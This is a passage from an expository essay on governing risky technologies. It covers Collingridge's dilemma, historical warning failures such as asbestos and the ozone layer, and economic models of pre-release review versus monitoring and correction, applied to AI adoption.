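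Croy applied this to computers in education, comparing systems that take over a teacher's decision, such as how to mark a piece of work, with systems that give the teacher information and analysis but leave the decision to them. Croy judged the second design easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to an unusual student and sometimes learn from a single case. Croy limited this conclusion to computers that are worse than people at judgement and learning, so it does not automatically extend to a system that matches the teacher at both.

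### Harms that flexibility cannot fix

De Jong (2025) raises newer criticisms in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*. Designers who want to make a technology adaptable have to guess which problems it will need to adapt to, so they need foresight after all. In practice, "flexibility" may also mean little more than a regular evaluation that changes nothing. Some harms call for precaution because later adjustment would not prevent them. De Jong's example is a large quantum computer, which could break the encryption that protects today's communications. Modifying the machine afterwards would not restore the secrecy of messages it had already decoded.

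Collingridge defines a decision as corrigible only if a mistake does small and repairable damage. He would therefore advise avoiding technologies that can do sudden and permanent damage. His method is seriously limited because people must first recognise which technologies those are.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, fear that applying Collingridge's criteria strictly could stop the development of new technologies altogether. They think people can manage the dilemma but not eliminate it.

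Liebert and Schmidt also question the picture of innovation behind the dilemma, which assumes that technology moves in a line from science to the market, that knowledge means predicting consequences, and that control comes from outside, for example from politicians. They add that Collingridge is vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins. Researchers themselves can influence what they develop, and much modern science has practical aims from the start, so an assessor can examine those aims early without forecasting the results. Liebert and Schmidt call their version of this *prospective technology assessment*, which the chapter *Technology and the future* describes as an assessment of science as well as technology.

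An earlier critic said that Collingridge separated technology from society. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, and his account of competition and expert bias supports him. Liebert and Schmidt are right that a laboratory's aims can reveal a lot, especially if the aims themselves are objectionable. But aims are a poor guide to unintended uses, as the history of ARPANET shows.

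People's values may change as well. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied how people gave new meanings to privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a computer with a camera, worn like spectacles. Both halves of the dilemma assume that people will recognise harm by a fixed standard once they have enough information. If a technology changes the standard, a reviewer could predict everything it will do and still misjudge how its users will feel about it.

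Kudina and Verbeek suggest studying such changes in values as they happen, as a modest way to anticipate where values are going. But this requires a device that people have at least heard of, and the people who discuss it online may not be typical of those who will later live with it. Their criticism is also a reason to keep decisions corrigible, because people who come to care more about privacy can act on that only if they have not become dependent on the product that threatens it.

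Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge was concerned with who gets to correct a decision. He wanted groups with different interests to share power over technology, each with a veto, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists openly arguing for one side. But he didn't explain how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how weaker groups could make powerful ones listen. A mistake that is easy to correct may therefore go uncorrected if the people it hurts have no influence.

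### Forty years of managing risk

Collingridge relied mainly on cases from before 1980. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, tests the dilemma against about forty years of later experience. He asks whether people knew enough about each risk to choose a response, and whether they had the legal, political and practical means to carry it out. He finds three kinds of case that societies have handled fairly well and three handled badly.

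The largest group of successes involves technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A factory may use a new process, but chemists already know what happens to its smoke and waste, so regulators can set limits without fully understanding the process. Regulators have usually acted late. They started to clean up cars, for example, only after millions were on the road. Parson counts these cases as successes because regulators caught up, but he adds that this works only if the environment doesn't suffer sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

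In the second group, people build precautions into complex systems because they cannot calculate the danger precisely. The main examples are civil aviation and nuclear power, which have several layers of protection, a limited number of skilled operators and broad agreement that safety has to be strict. Parson cites a projection that about 4,000 people will eventually die of cancer caused by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in addition to about 35 who died soon after it. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

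Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples of an inflexible technology. Parson's verdict is compatible with this because Parson counted deaths, while Collingridge was concerned with how hard it is to reverse a decision. A country can run its reactors safely and still find that it cannot afford to abandon them. Parson also notes that many countries, including the United States, have no sound solution for their most dangerous nuclear waste.

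The third group is scientific experiments that some experts thought might cause a catastrophe. These include early work on combining DNA from different organisms, experiments that made dangerous flu viruses easier to transmit between mammals, and particle colliders. Scientists knew very little about the chance of disaster, but governments paid for much of the research and could delay it while experts studied the danger. The early DNA work and the collider experiments went ahead without a catastrophe. The virus research was still under a US funding moratorium when Parson wrote. He admits that the good results may have been luck and the expert reviews may have been more ritual than real assessment.

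Societies did worse when a harm arose in a previously unknown way. In the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer. Smog, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals followed a similar pattern. Companies were already using the products on a large scale, so honest scientific doubt mixed with arguments from people with money at stake. Parson concludes that a new way of causing harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

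The next difficult group of risks depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the savings. Smartphones have affected road safety and teenagers' social lives. Such effects are hard to foresee. A rule about the device may miss the behaviour that causes the harm, while rules about behaviour are harder to enforce and more likely to interfere with people's freedom.

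Parson puts artificial intelligence in the last group, which he calls weakly defined technologies, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and several others. People use one name for many methods and purposes, then argue about whether all of it is dangerous. A law based on the name may cover harmless activities and leave out harmful ones, or developers may avoid it with a small technical change.

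For the difficult cases, Parson recommends more speculative but disciplined assessments, and some controls before the evidence is complete. He therefore rejects the premise that a government needs good grounds to expect harm before it restricts a technology. He wants regulators to be able to tighten or loosen these controls as they learn, so the controls themselves would be corrigible. He recognises the drawback that this would shift power from elected officials to expert ones.

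Parson grouped these cases after he knew how they had turned out, and he warns that the groups overlap and leave some risks out. The groups are more useful for asking questions about a new risk than for predicting how it will turn out.

### Which AI risks people can judge early

Parson's objection to broad names is a reason to judge particular AI risks separately. Reviewers have the best chance of judging a risk before release if it works in a familiar way. Security specialists already know how attackers use stolen passwords and software flaws to damage a company, so a reviewer can concentrate on how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities. A data centre's electricity and water use is even easier to estimate.

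Aviation and nuclear power suggest that strong precautions can make up for some of what reviewers don't know. Frontier AI resembles these industries in that a few skilled companies build the models and often run them on computers they control. But airlines and nuclear operators learn from standard designs that stay in service for years, while AI developers often make major changes to their systems. Parson observes that knowledge of the risks gets worse again after such changes. Calls for strict limits on AI have also met forceful opposition, whereas hardly anyone disputes that nuclear reactors need them.

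Tests before release cannot measure social consequences such as effects on jobs, education and personal relationships. Collingridge's advice is more useful here, and much of it applies to customers rather than developers. An employer who keeps staff able to do the work without the model can stop using it within weeks if adopting it turns out to be a mistake, whereas one who has dismissed them may need years to replace them.

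Reviewers are least able to catch harms that nobody has thought of. A chemist who tested chlorofluorocarbons only for the dangers known before the 1970s would have had no reason to examine the ozone layer. A reviewer who tests a model for every danger on a list can miss an unlisted one in the same way.

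## How warning systems work and how past warnings were treated

Once people use a technology, somebody may notice a danger that its reviewers missed. A warning system depends on that person and on everyone who must pass the warning on to an official or manager who can act on it. *Late lessons from early warnings*, by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, is the best-known collection of cases where this failed. The European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers, published it in 2001 and a second volume in 2013.

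### From a harm to a remedy

A harm first has to leave a trace that someone could connect to its cause. This connection was hard to make for asbestos, a fibrous mineral used for insulation and fireproofing. Gee and Greenberg explain in *Asbestos* that the lung cancers it causes usually appear 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes the dust, and that mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years. By then a worker may have changed jobs several times, and smoking is another possible explanation for lung cancer. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but the two together multiply it by more than 50. With diethylstilboestrol, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, the trace appeared in the next generation, when some daughters of women who had taken it developed a rare vaginal cancer.

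Someone then has to record the trace. In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a British government inquiry about a patient with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient had said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Nobody on the inquiry checked whether the other nine had died, and it did not include asbestos among the causes of industrial disease.

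Without records, officials can mistake a lack of reported harm for safety. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and the government reassured the public that there was no evidence of cows passing it to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, researchers did not begin to test this until 1989, and eventually found that cows did pass it on. Looking only at survivors can also mislead people. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the company's annual party, overlooking the colleagues who had died.

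People also have to be able to tell a recorded warning sign from ordinary variation and faulty measurements. Before scientists confirmed the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, an ozone-monitoring satellite programme had already detected a large loss. The scientists handling the data thought the readings were suspect and set them aside. Discarding implausible values keeps instrument errors out of the data, but it can also remove evidence of real changes that nobody expected.

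Next, somebody has to believe the warning. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, described the "evil" effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and two other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Policymakers and politicians received these reports and did not act on them, though nobody had refuted them. People who stand to lose money may also resist a warning. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a manufacturer of asbestos products, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

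Believing a warning does little good unless the belief reaches someone with the power to act. Britain's agriculture ministry waited about 17 months to tell the Department of Health about BSE, and told it then only because it needed the department's consent to leave sick cattle in the human food chain. By 1918, some American and Canadian insurers believed the warnings about asbestos enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers, which protected the insurers but did not reduce the workers' exposure to dust. Even a law may not solve the problem. Britain introduced asbestos rules in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

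Weak evidence can justify a remedy that would do little harm if the evidence turned out to be wrong. In September 1854 the physician John Snow investigated a cholera outbreak in London and found that nearly all the victims had drunk from one pump. Most experts thought that cholera spread through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had rejected Snow's theory as "untenable". But the authorities removed the pump handle the day after he recommended it. If Snow had been wrong, residents would have had to fetch water elsewhere for a while, as the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the first volume points out. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost was so low that the authorities could act before the scientific argument was settled. The removal probably gets too much credit for ending the outbreak, which was already declining.

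### Why most alarms can be false

Even careful, honest officials can dismiss a warning when most of the alarms they see are false. Suppose that a regulator receives 10,000 reports about a product, and 10 of them describe a real danger. Staff use a filter that catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 9 real reports and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real. An investigator will open about 55 empty cases for every real one and may start to expect every case to be empty.

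Catching every real danger would hardly improve the filter, because only 10 of its 510 alarms would be real. Flagging fewer harmless reports would help much more. If the filter flagged 0.5 per cent of them instead of 5 per cent, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and about 15 per cent of all alarms would be real.

Staff could also put every flagged report through a second test with the same error rates as the first. About 8 real dangers and 25 false alarms would remain, so roughly one alarm in four would be real, but the regulator would miss two of the ten dangers instead of one. The second test also has to make different mistakes from the first, because if the same misleading detail triggers both, they will flag the same harmless reports.

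Another solution is to look where danger is more common. If 100 of the 10,000 reports were real, the original filter would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so again about 15 per cent of the alarms would be real. Researchers made progress on asbestos by examining people who had worked with it for decades. A company that scans requests to an AI model for signs of misuse has a harder task, because nearly all of its users are harmless and it may not know which ones to watch.

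### Asbestos and the ozone layer

For the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency selected 14 well-known hazards, including overfishing, BSE and several industrial chemicals. It chose cases where people by then knew enough about the effects to judge how governments had responded. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did about it, what losses their actions or inaction caused, and what others could learn.

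Many authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. They knew their subjects well, but they had also spent years trying to get people to listen. The second volume added 20 cases, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to that volume explains that its authors had again already studied their cases extensively, but this time they had to answer seven questions and peer reviewers checked their work.

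The table gives the main dates for asbestos in Britain and for the ozone layer.

| Harm | First warning | Accepted proof | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, a lung disease | 1898 | 1930 | Dust rules in 1931, with little enforcement; stricter rules in 1969 |
| Cancers from asbestos | 1932 | 1955 for lung cancer; 1964 for mesothelioma | Stricter limits in the 1980s; a ban in 1999 |
| Loss of ozone | 1974 | After the 1987 treaty | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 |

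The proof for asbestosis came from a government study of 363 workers. Two inspectors found the disease in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. They examined only current employees, so they probably underestimated the problem. The 1931 rules that followed were the first of their kind in the world, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect insulation workers, who used the finished products and often breathed more dust.

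The dates depend on what counts as a warning. *Asbestos and disease* (2024), a review of the medical literature, puts the early published warnings in the 1930s. By that dating, little medical evidence had appeared in the first three decades, so officials were not ignoring the danger then. But Britain still took 35 years to ban asbestos after 1964, when most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma.

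The delay was partly because conditions in the factories kept improving. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that employers now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody could prove him wrong for decades, and by then employers had improved conditions again and could repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It affects any product that changes faster than its harms appear, because the evidence always concerns an older version.

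A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 deaths and illnesses expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure, and the estimate depends on builders having been able to manage without asbestos in 1965. Gee and Greenberg note that substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and for some uses much earlier. Asbestos also saved some lives by preventing fires.

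Governments responded to ozone loss much faster. After Molina and Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the United States banned the use of CFCs in aerosol cans. The European Environment Agency dates the ban to 1977, while the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* gives 1978. European countries agreed to voluntary limits on CFC production in 1979. In 1985, Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which they had found through research begun for another purpose.

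Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to control CFCs and similar chemicals. According to the Open University, they did so before anyone had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs, and without definite examples of harm to people or ecosystems. They later made the controls stricter, and countries have now phased out almost 99 per cent of the production and use of these chemicals. Even so, the treaty came 13 years after the first warning. The governments also had some luck, because Farman's team found the hole after the satellite programme had failed to report it.

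### The warnings that came to nothing

A regulator can't use these histories to estimate what share of warnings turn out to be right. The editors chose harms that scientists now accept as real, so every warning in the cases was correct. In the example of the 10,000 reports, this would be like studying the 9 true alarms and leaving out the 500 false ones. The European Environment Agency admitted that all 14 cases were "false negatives", its term for missed harms. It had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but found none of them convincing.

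Maynard, in a review also called *Late lessons from early warnings*, found this odd, because unnecessary precaution is very hard to identify afterwards. If a company abandons a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether the drug would have hurt anyone. Maynard thought the book useful but concluded that we can't know how often regulators get things right.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to answer the objection by examining alleged false alarms. They collected 88 cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, including people from industry and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner describe the method further in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume.

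The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where they could.

Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In about a third, the danger was real, as with acid rain, which had damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including the health effects of mobile phones, scientists had not settled whether the danger was real. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers, or cases where removing one risk would have created another.

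The four genuine false alarms were about a crop disease, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and swine flu. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and committed $135 million to producing the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme stopped, and some of them died as a result.

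One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought this would be too slow, because in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived early and health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before it spread widely. Their reasoning was sensible, even though the decision not to wait turned out badly. When a remedy takes longer to apply, officials have to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

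Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but complained that Hansen and colleagues used "questionable criteria" to label highly uncertain risks as real. The criteria do make a false alarm hard to prove, because it can take decades to show with high confidence that something is harmless. A mistaken restriction may stay in the unsettled category until then. Hansen and colleagues also excluded alarms that harmed people without any government action. One was the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

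Four out of 88 therefore does not measure how often precaution fails, because the researchers started with accusations that critics had chosen to publish. Such a list would leave out the drugs Maynard had in mind. The study is good evidence that critics have often called real or unsettled risks false alarms. Hansen and Tickner go further and call the fear of false alarms "misplaced", but supporting that claim would require a count of all warnings, including those nobody wrote about.

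### Drugs after approval

Statistics on medicines are better, because regulators know which new drugs they have approved and can follow all of them. Companies test a drug before sale, but a trial may involve only a few thousand people. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case, and one case may look like a coincidence. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore report suspected side effects once the drug is on sale, and regulators look for problems that occur more often than expected.

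In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined how often this led to action. They followed 222 newly approved drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted a safety event when a drug left the market for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American label), or was the subject of a public safety notice from the regulator.

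There were 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent. Only three were withdrawals, and the rest were split almost equally between boxed warnings and safety notices. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Even after a demanding review, about a third of these drugs had a problem serious enough for the regulator to announce something new. This supports having both a review and a warning system. Doctors could go on prescribing nearly all of these drugs with better information, so the finding doesn't mean that a third should have stayed off the market. The researchers also counted official actions, not injuries, so a regulator will have more safety events if it watches more closely and none if it ignores its reports.

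The 4.2-year delay, during which patients kept taking the drugs, is similarly ambiguous. Some of it passed before enough people had taken a drug for a rare effect to appear, and some while officials investigated and decided what to do. A quicker regulator could shorten only the second part.

### Learning from near misses in aviation

Aviation has an advantage over medicine because many of its warnings come before anyone is hurt. A pilot who descends too early but sees the ground in time knows that something went wrong, while a patient may come close to liver failure without ever finding out.

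In December 1974 a TWA airliner struck a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too soon. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the pilots at TWA.

The US aviation regulator and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA staff remove the names, look for hazards and alert the organisations that can fix them. The regulator does not use the reports to penalise people, unless they concern a crime or an accident. It will also usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within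 ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them. But one clear account of a confusing chart may be enough for investigators to correct it, which will help every pilot who uses the chart. Similarly, because aircraft designs are standard, a fault in one aeroplane is probably present in hundreds of others, and a regulator can order repairs to all of them.

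Even a good reporting system depends on someone deciding to act. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model while Boeing worked on changing the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, so they could have grounded it quickly after the first.

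### When a warning comes in time

A warning system is most useful when a harm starts small, is easy to see, grows slowly and can be reversed. Near misses are valuable because they let people learn about a danger with almost no harm done. If the first sign of a danger is a disaster, a warning system can only help prevent the next one.

Harm can build up before anyone knows about it. Gee and Greenberg show that British asbestos imports peaked some 50 to 60 years before the expected peak in mesothelioma deaths. Even if a government had banned asbestos as soon as the first cases appeared, people who had already breathed the dust would have kept falling ill.

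How fast a harm grows matters in relation to how long it takes to detect and stop it. If that takes two years, a harm that doubles every two years will be twice as large by the time the remedy works, while one that doubles every two months will be about 4,000 times as large. An agency that has coped well with slow-growing harms may not realize that its procedures are too slow for fast-growing ones.

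Finally, stopping the cause has to stop the damage. When a company withdraws a drug, patients can stop taking it within days, and many side effects will fade. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for many years after factories stop making them, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. A ban on asbestos leaves it in existing buildings, and workers still have to remove it safely when those buildings are demolished.

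## When reviewing first costs less than watching and correcting

A review that kept asbestos out of buildings would have been very valuable. But reviews also delay useful products and stop some of them altogether. A government choosing between reviewing a product first and correcting it later has to weigh the harm a review would prevent against the benefits it would delay or block.

### A simple comparison

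Suppose a company has finished a product. The government can allow it at once and rely on a warning system, or require a review first. The table defines the relevant quantities and gives them invented values, with money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the product is harmful | 0.05 |
| s | Share of harmful products that a review catches | 0.6 |
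| h | Harm per month while a harmful product is in use | 2,000 |
| L | Response time in months | Varies |
| I | Harm that nobody can undo | 0, then 10,000 |
| b | Benefit lost for each month of delay | 100 |
| T | Length of the review in months | 1 |
| f | Share of harmless products that a review wrongly refuses | 0.02 |
| B | Benefit lost when a review refuses a harmless product | 1,200 |

If the government allows the product at once, the expected harm is p × (h × L + I). A review prevents a share s of that harm. The harmful products it misses do the same damage under either approach, so they don't affect the choice. In return, everyone waits T months for the product, and the review sometimes refuses a harmless one. Reviewing first therefore costs less when:

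p × s × (h × L + I) > b × T + (1 − p) × f × B

With the values in the table, the right side is 122.8, of which 100 is the cost of delay and 22.8 is the cost of wrong refusals. Without permanent harm, the left side is 60 for each month of response time, so reviewing first costs less once the response takes more than about two months. If a harmful product also does $10 billion of permanent damage, the left side rises by 300, and reviewing first costs less even if the response is instant.

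These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real product, and changing one of them can reverse the answer. With no permanent harm, if either 1 product in 100 is harmful instead of 1 in 20, or the review lasts six months instead of one, a review is worthwhile only when the response takes more than about ten months. If the review catches only 20 per cent of harmful products, the threshold is about six months. A slow or weak review can therefore be worse than watching and correcting, even when the product might do serious damage.

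The formula leaves out several things that could matter in practice:

- **Growth.** It treats harm as steady. If harm started at $2 billion a month and doubled in the second month, a review would pay once the response took more than about a month and a half.
- **Repairs.** A review may find a fault that the developer can fix before release, so it can be useful without refusing anything. On the other side, somebody has to pay the reviewers.
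- **The cost of the remedy.** Withdrawing a product can be expensive in itself. This is Collingridge's control cost, and it would have to go on the left side.
- **Who gains and who loses.** A developer may collect most of the benefits while strangers suffer most of the harm.

The formula also assumes that the government decides once, with the information it has. A government that can learn more before deciding may do better.

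### The value of being able to wait

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a government that can develop wild land now or preserve it and decide later. Because development is permanent, only preservation leaves both options open.

Suppose a dam would earn 20 in its first few years. After that, people will find out whether the flooded valley was ordinary or precious, which are equally likely. The dam will bring a further gain of 120 if the valley was ordinary and a loss of 100 if it was precious. Building now has an expected value of 30, while waiting has an expected value of 60. A government that waits gives up the first 20, but it learns what the valley is worth and builds only if the valley is ordinary.

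Waiting is better because it lets the government avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 100. The chance to learn is therefore worth 50, more than the 20 lost by waiting. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The government in the example cares only about the average result, so this value doesn't depend on it being averse to risk.

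The result also depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could remove it at no cost, building first would be worth 80, because the government would collect the early earnings and still avoid the loss. Building first would still be better if removal cost less than 40.

Quasi-option value gives a reason to wait only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD adds that benefits, like costs, can be irreversible. For example, when a regulator delays a drug that would have saved a patient's life, approving it later doesn't help that patient.

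### If people learn by waiting

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) later applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy in which each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot switch back.

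Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

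This can take decades. In the example, a disaster costs between one and five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that have switched are stuck with the new technology. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, every industry adopts the new one within about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

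Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes a permanent mistake worse. They discount future gains and losses at 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate. When the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

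The example also assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting loses almost nothing in the early years. With the slower rate of improvement, the paper's formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years. Waiting would lose more if the new technology were already much better than the old one.

Left alone, companies would switch to the technology too early, because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry, but it would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A simpler improvement is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, and let the others use it.

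The model's most important assumption for choosing between review and warning is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might teach people more, and leave that question to later work.

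### If people learn from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls this "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", which doesn't require adoption.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each period. A government that could learn nothing would refuse it, because the average result is a loss of 0.05 per period. But if everyone uses AI in the first period, the government will find out whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if so. The government then expects to lose 0.05 in the first period and gain 0.65 in the second, so adopting AI quickly is worth 0.60, even though the government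 expects it to do more harm than good at first.

If nobody can withdraw AI once people have adopted it, full adoption leads to an expected loss of 0.10 over the two periods. Trying AI in half the economy is still worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.10, because if AI is harmful, there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will find out in time to protect the other half.

The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period, according to Gans. A government is optimistic if it would allow AI even if it could learn nothing more, and pessimistic if it would refuse AI in that case.

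| How people learn | People can withdraw AI | People cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory or with time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic government should be more careful when a decision is permanent. They disagree about speed mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. Delay gives people time to find a harm that a year of laboratory work would reveal, but the government learns nothing by waiting if only use would reveal the harm.

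Neither assumption holds for every harm. Gans thinks that laboratory learning works when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world, and says governments already rely on it for drugs and building codes. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For instance, AI may discourage students from studying by making their work harder to assess, but over several years it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial could detect the first effect and miss the second.

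Gans's argument for speed is limited because, in his model, a harmful technology does no further damage once people withdraw it. If harmful AI also did permanent damage in the first period, the experiment in the example would no longer be worthwhile once that damage exceeded about 1.7. Quick adoption is therefore a reasonable way to find out that a classroom tool is disappointing, but a dangerous one for testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

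A country that adopts AI early bears the harms itself, while other countries learn about them from its experience. Gans points out that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning, because each country would prefer another to go first.

### If the regulator doesn't know how people learn

A regulator may not know whether use or time will reveal more about a technology's danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in one model. A company chooses how widely to spread a technology in each period and cannot later scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger, but it stands to gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does.

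The proposed solution is a limit on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may expand more slowly because it has seen bad news or expects to learn something useful by waiting. Since the company is more willing than society to take risks, society also gains when the company holds back. The regulator can therefore guarantee a minimum result without knowing how the company learns.

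Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. Otherwise, a company might expand quickly, hoping the regulator would give in. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale, can enforce the limit, and has a reasonable starting estimate of the danger.

### Testing first, paying afterwards

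A government could also leave the timing to companies and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that had to pay for all of it would have a good reason to test its product before release. The government would then need to know much less about the product.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither compulsory testing nor official approval was enough to produce the best result. When testing was cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to it, even if developers could not pay for all the damage.

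Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles changed their conclusion when they looked more closely at disagreement about risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they assume that developers may honestly believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose a product would earn its developer $50 million but might do $1 billion of damage. A regulator who puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent expects a loss of $100 million and would not release the product. A developer who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects a loss of only $10 million and releases it, even though the law would make the developer pay for all the damage.

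A tax before release has a similar problem. To correct developers' decisions, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, which would give them a reason to say they were worried.

Guerreiro and his co-authors propose instead that the product be tested on a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves or withdraws it. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator can skip the test and allow full release. A larger test is more likely to reveal a harm but exposes more people to it, so the regulator has to balance the two. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will use as many testers as the rules allow.

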